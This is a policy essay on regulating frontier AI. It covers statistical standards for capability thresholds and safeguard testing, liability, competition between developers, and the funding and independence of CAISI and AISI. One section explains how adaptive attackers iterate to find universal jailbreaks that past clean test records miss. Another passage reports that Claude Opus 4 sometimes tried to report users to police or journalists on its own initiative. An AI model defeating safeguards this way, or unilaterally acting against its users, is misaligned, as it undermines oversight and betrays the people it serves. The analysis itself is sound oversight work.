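The AI Office has shown that it will ask questions and follow up when the answers are inadequate. It has not yet publicly ruled on whether a company's risk levels were too lax or its safety margin too thin, so nobody knows how strictly it will interpret the code. Three campaign groups pointed out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including test results.

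### Making a vague threshold testable

OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. A standard could settle much of this disagreement before the test begins. The following example uses invented numbers.

The standard defines a novice as someone who has taken one university laboratory course. It specifies a harmless substitute task that requires similar skills to making the weapon. NIST advises that a substitute task be at least as easy as the real one, because otherwise novices might fail the substitute but still be able to do the real task.

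The company recruits 200 novices and randomly divides them into two groups of 100. Both groups get six weeks and internet access, and one also gets the model with its safeguards removed. Under the standard, the model counts as High unless the company can show, with 95% confidence, that access to it raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points.

Suppose five of 100 people succeed without the model and nine of 100 succeed with it. The model seems to add four percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% range runs from about −3 to 11. The company can't rule out an increase of ten points, so it must treat the model as High. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between about 0.5 and 7.5 points, and the model would stay below the threshold.

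A laboratory study with 800 novices would be slow and expensive. Many companies would probably rather accept the High rating and add the safeguards, which is a reasonable result when the danger is uncertain. If the standard instead treated a model as safe until a study proved it dangerous, a company could avoid the rating by running a study too small to provide that proof.

The figure of ten points is a decision about how much extra danger the public should bear, not a scientific finding. A public body has a better claim to make that decision than the company selling the model. Officials could also set stricter figures for worse harms. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure.

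### What a clean test record proves

The same company might next want to show that its safeguards work. Suppose its testers try 300 harmful requests and the safeguards block every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may by chance have missed the requests that would get through.

If each request has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that none of *n* independent requests gets through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none does, the highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives roughly 3/*n*.

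| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A run of 300 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If people made a million similar requests, up to 10,000 could get through. A single failure among the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

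The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 versions of each of ten questions, and the safeguards treat all the versions of a question alike, the testers have run only ten independent trials. The upper bound is then about 26%.

An adaptive attacker is a more serious violation of the formula's assumption that each attempt is a random draw from the same pool of requests. The attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the 1% bound, though correct for requests drawn from the same pool as the test, doesn't apply. Once an attempt works, the attacker can reuse it and post it online. A safeguard that blocked all 300 test requests might fail almost every time against a jailbreak that someone finds on the 500th try.

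Measuring the effort needed to break the safeguards makes more sense for such attackers. A standard could require that several skilled teams, each with 200 hours and full knowledge of the safeguards, fail to find a universal jailbreak. Each team then counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries. If three teams fail, the chance that a fourth similar team would succeed could still be as high as 63%, using the exact form of the formula because *n* is so small. Few companies could hire enough teams to get that figure down to 1%, so companies also need account monitoring and a quick way to fix any jailbreak the next team finds.

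### Reasonable care in court

Such guidance can spread knowledge that no single company has. CAISI based AI 800-2 partly on its work with several leading developers, so a small company can learn from tests it could not have run itself. Beers also thinks that American standards could help the government argue abroad that its companies are already working towards safety and need less foreign regulation. That argument is harder to make now that several of those companies have signed the European code.

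Her suggestion about "reasonable care" could have more effect. In an American negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers could cite NIST's advice on red teams and show that the developer relied on two employees testing the model for a week. Without published guidance, they would need other evidence to persuade the court that a careful developer would have done more.

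The developer would reply that the guide is voluntary, unfinished and, by NIST's own account, based on immature methods. A final version would be much more useful to the hospital. It would also help a careful developer show that it had followed recognised practice. Even then, the hospital would have to prove separately that better testing would have prevented the attack. Beers cites no case in which a court has used AI guidance this way.

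Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practices as reasonable. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A weak AI standard might therefore give companies less protection from liability than they hope for.

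### Slow standards and company influence

Standards can make immature methods permanent. A company that has paid to comply with one test has little reason to develop a better one, and a buyer may refuse a product that passed a different test.

METR's findings from November 2026 make this worry more serious. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR measured software tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. It reported that the length of task models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, when the comment period for the guide to misuse closed. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. A benchmark of one-hour tasks would now be little help in telling which model was more dangerous.

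At that pace, the tasks become almost 50% longer during a 60-day comment period, and about three times as long in the six months between reports under the European code. The code partly addresses this by requiring an earlier update if a model's abilities change materially. Standards will also last longer if they describe how to choose a test and when to retire it, rather than name a particular benchmark. NIST and the European code both let companies use other methods that work at least as well, although someone then has to judge whether they do.

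NIST is trying to work faster. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, its "Zero Drafts" programme publishes early texts so people can comment sooner, beginning with templates for describing AI models and datasets. But slow drafting is only part of the problem, since the guide to misuse went through two drafts in six months and then stalled.

Another worry is that companies will write the rules meant to restrain them. The AI Alliance, an association founded by IBM and Meta, commented on the first draft of NIST's guide to managing misuse, and it reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The European chairs held special workshops for developers. This doesn't prove that either text became weaker. Developers know which tests are practical, and a standard written without them might require tests that can't be carried out.

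The danger is greater when outsiders can't see what the companies asked for. CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, although it warns that they may become public. Publishing them, with a short explanation of each major change, would let readers check whether CAISI dropped a requirement because it was unworkable or because a company found it expensive.

### When a rival releases first

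Competition puts the most pressure on thresholds. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a developer can argue that its own release would add little danger. Beers wants CAISI's guidance to cover this case, including when the rival is Chinese.

The argument about added danger is sometimes right. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a filter on a second model won't stop a determined attacker. The argument is weaker if the rival's model runs only on the rival's own computers, because the rival could still repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Attackers could then switch to the second model if it were also weakly protected.

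Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose criminals succeed in 10% of attacks with existing tools, and each developer allows its model to add one percentage point to the rate already possible. The first release raises the rate to 11%, and the tenth raises it to 20%, double the original, even though every developer has kept to its rule. NIST's advice to compare a model with existing tools, including other AI models, has this weakness if developers keep updating the comparison. A standard could avoid it by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date. OpenAI already uses the tools of 2021 this way, but only to decide which capabilities to track.

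The European code has no general exception for companies responding to a rival's release. A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It could respond to a rival by raising the level of risk it accepts, but it would have to explain the change and send the AI Office the full text within five business days. If both companies sell in the EU, officials could then question both. This gives the careful company some assurance that its rival can't simply ignore the same rules. Voluntary American guidance can't provide that assurance. The code's security rules do exempt a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

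American guidance could take rivals' weaker safeguards into account without letting rivals set the threshold. A developer that wanted to lower a safeguard would first need an independent evaluator, or CAISI, to confirm that a rival's model was as dangerous and as poorly protected as the developer claimed. The developer would announce the change in advance and reverse it if the rival fixed or withdrew the model. It could lower only the protections that the rival's release had made useless. For example, a freely available model that helps with known biological weapons might justify dropping a filter on the same information, but not a filter that blocks help with designing new weapons.

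## Staff, money and independence of the public bodies

CAISI would need enough skilled people and computers to check companies' claims, such as a claim that a rival's model is badly protected. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CNAS reported that OpenAI's Stargate programme should bring $500 billion of investment in American data centres over four years. At that rate, Stargate would spend CAISI's yearly budget in about 42 minutes. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so CAISI doesn't need a budget that large, but it has to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies.

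### CAISI and AISI compared

AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, planned £66 million for AISI in 2025–26 and £60 million (roughly $80 million) in each of the following four years. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one, apparently because it also counts half of a $10 million federal loan to CAISI. Inflation will reduce what AISI's flat budget can buy, but AISI can plan several years ahead, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to fund it each year.

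AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's latest annual report. It has over three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISI depends more on what others lend it, such as the computing power Anthropic promised government testers in June. Such help is valuable, since the model access that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators for free would have cost the equivalent of 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

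CAISI also can't match what companies pay. CNAS found that the best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget request for AI evaluation paid $164,000. In November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. If a government expert costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 experts and leave nothing for computers. At $400,000 each, which is probably closer to what OpenAI spends, it would pay for 25.

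These figures understate what the United States can do, because CAISI can call on the NSA and the national laboratories through the TRAINS Taskforce. But some of the other agencies have become weaker. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the president proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says that political dismissals at the top of the NSA last year could hamper its role in reviewing new models.

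Transformer points out that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may reflect the difference in resources, but it is weak evidence that CAISI's staff lack skill. They found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and may report some findings only in secret. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

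### Four months, three directors

CAISI's mandate changed before its leadership did. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre became the industry's main point of contact for testing. A month later, the AI Action Plan also required it to study Chinese models for censorship and propaganda.

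In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because it disliked Anthropic. The department then announced that it had picked Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

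Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why both men had left. He called it dangerous to leave CAISI without a permanent head while Chinese models were improving so fast. In November Raman was still doing both jobs.

The White House has become more directly involved with CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with Commerce, but a Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the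 White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. Britain offers some support for this view. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and according to Transformer, AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI does. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before Lutnick restricted the model, but its results apparently had little effect on his decision.

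CAISI, unlike AISI, no longer publishes its results on American models, which is a bigger worry than the reporting line. If an official toned down a result, only people inside the government would know.

### Who should lead?

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA decide which models to review and puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. Commerce has only an advisory role in designing the test, but it used its export-control powers against Anthropic within days of the order. National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that the White House did not list CAISI among the agencies in the clearinghouse.

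Personal rivalries have made this worse. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Amazon had taken its concerns about Fable 5 to Bessent, although he does not oversee AI testing.

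In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs a body that tests frontier models. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

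CNAS had argued a year earlier that CAISI should lead on AI risks. Every agency needs some knowledge of AI, but few can afford people who understand the most advanced models, so it makes sense to gather those people in one place and have them advise the rest. CAISI also tests American models before release. Cheaper and foreign models usually catch up soon afterwards, so these tests give the whole government some warning of what criminals will be able to do next.

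Rosen and Covino want the intelligence director's office to collect information on AI risks and pass it to the agencies that defend networks, because that office already handles classified reports on foreign threats. CAISI would supply what companies and outside testers report. Clayton's appointment looks like a step towards this plan, but Rosen and Covino wanted his office to gather and share information, while Trump has asked him to coordinate policy and keep America ahead in AI. An office that has to share warnings and also keep America ahead may find it awkward to circulate a warning that would slow an American company down.

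The Brennan Center is more concerned about the Treasury. It says the department understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI as a whole. The Center wants Congress to set testing standards and decide who is in charge, and notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority.

OpenAI also wants a bigger role for CAISI. In its federal blueprint, it proposes that CAISI's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member, and that the centre get classified computing and the power to pay competitive salaries. The plan's compulsory testing would apply to OpenAI as well as its rivals.

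But OpenAI would be choosing a fairly lenient regulator, since CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This is reasonable, since an underfunded agency could otherwise delay every new model in the country. But developers would then have less to fear from an underfunded CAISI than from a well-funded one, so Congress would need to provide the money before relying on the deadline.

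Of these candidates, CAISI has the best claim to make the technical judgements, with the intelligence agencies supplying what they know about attackers. The Commerce Department is an imperfect place for it because the department's main purpose is to help the economy grow. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State departments. Energy already has secure laboratories and weapons experts. Defense would bring military knowledge, but it is a customer of the companies CAISI tests.

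### When the examiner is also a customer

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the classified hacking test and judges the results, and that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. If officials setting the test overlooked a way of using a model to attack a power station, the same officials would judge the results.

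The NSA also uses these models. Mitchell, citing Axios, wrote in April that the agency was working with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws, and it might want to keep such a model from others for longer than public safety requires. There is no evidence that this interest has affected a decision, but the reviews are secret, so evidence would probably not have emerged even if it had.

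The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose dispute with Anthropic shows how badly relations between a customer and a supplier can break down. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered the government to stop using its products. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that might let an enemy tamper with military systems.

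A federal judge later concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's account of 16 June, though a higher court could still disagree. The government never broke with Anthropic completely. The NSA was using Mythos while its parent department called Anthropic a risk to national security, and Bessent's worries about what the model could do to banks helped to reopen talks between the company and the White House. By the end of June Anthropic had promised the Commerce Department earlier access to its new models.

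Any customer may leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the blacklisting was also meant to make Anthropic lose other business. A company in a similar dispute today would know that an agency of the same department decides whether its next model needs a review, and that the department's technology chief helps to lead the new task force. That gives it a reason to concede on the contract or to tell the testers less. The removal of Burns suggests that the feud has already deprived CAISI of a director whom Transformer calls highly respected.

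### Dependence on the companies

Officials can also be too close to the companies. CAISI needs a company's consent to test its unreleased model, and companies have reasons to refuse. According to CNAS, one developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on weapons tests because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation. Openness can also unfairly hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when told to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found that several rivals' models sometimes did the same.

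A testing body that depends on companies' goodwill has a motive to phrase its findings gently. It may also be unable to test some of their models. Rosen and Covino think the existing agreements cover only models due for public release, although the models companies keep for their own use may be more capable. They want CAISI to negotiate access to those as well, which would again require the companies to agree.

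The public bodies also rely on AI companies for expertise. AISI draws some of its staff from leading AI companies, and CAISI's best-known researcher came from OpenAI. Banning such hires would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. It would be more sensible to make them sell their shares and keep them from working on their former employer's models for a year or two, though losing even one reviewer would hamper a team of a few dozen. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve of outside experts, cleared in advance and ready to join the government in a crisis. This reserve would need similar rules, because in an emergency at one company, the best-informed reservists might work for its competitors.

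Companies can also influence officials in ways unrelated to testing. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers gave large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had already left his White House job when he reportedly secured the shorter review period in the executive order. These facts make it harder to believe that officials always put technical evidence first, though they don't prove that anyone bought a decision.

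### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's work. These centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and parts of MITRE, are private non-profit organisations that do long-term research for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

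A second team could find errors in the benchmark or challenge a doubtful score. This would take time and money, but the federation considers both manageable. The two teams would have to work at the same time, because the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The shortage of analysts at Carnegie Mellon suggests that money may be the larger obstacle.

The centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The federation wants the Defense Department to choose them, and a centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to contradict the NSA. CNAS suggests using the centre that MITRE already runs for the Commerce Department, which would at least put the assessor under a different department. It also warns that outside centres can't replace the government's own experts, because some of the work is too secret to hand over.

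The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. For example, they might admit any company that runs a regional power grid's control systems and can keep a model secure. A small utility could then see whether it qualified, and an official would find it harder to favour a friend. Writing the rules would cost very little. Officials would be less free to add a partner quickly, but they could keep an exception for emergencies and explain later how they had used it.

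### A law and a steady budget

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can change its name, tasks and leaders as it likes. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would also order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, with the bill's money, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

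A statute would make CAISI harder to close and might help it recruit people who want a secure job. It would do less to protect CAISI's judgement because, unless the law said otherwise, the White House could still replace the director and other agencies could still ignore the results. Congress could require CAISI to send its findings to the relevant committees at the same time as to the White House. That would take almost no money or effort and would make a softened report easier to spot. One drawback of a statute is that Congress would have to amend CAISI's duties when the technology changed.

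Estimates of the right budget vary by a factor of five.

| Yearly budget for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| CNAS | $59.2 million |
| Rosen and Covino | at least $84 million |
| Amendment that Obernolte offered and withdrew | $100 million |

Obernolte called the $20 million in his bill insufficient, but said nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The bill also caps the number of top technical experts CAISI can hire, so extra money might not bring in the people it most lacks. CNAS's figure would be about 0.05% of what American investors put into AI in 2024. At the assumed cost of $250,000 per expert, it could pay for 120 people and leave nearly $30 million for computing and other expenses.

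The bill only authorises that money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. Lawmakers could instead charge large developers a fee, as New York will for its new AI office. This would tie CAISI's income to the industry, which could weaken its independence. However, a company could stop lending staff and computing power after a bad test result, but it couldn't withhold a fee fixed by law.
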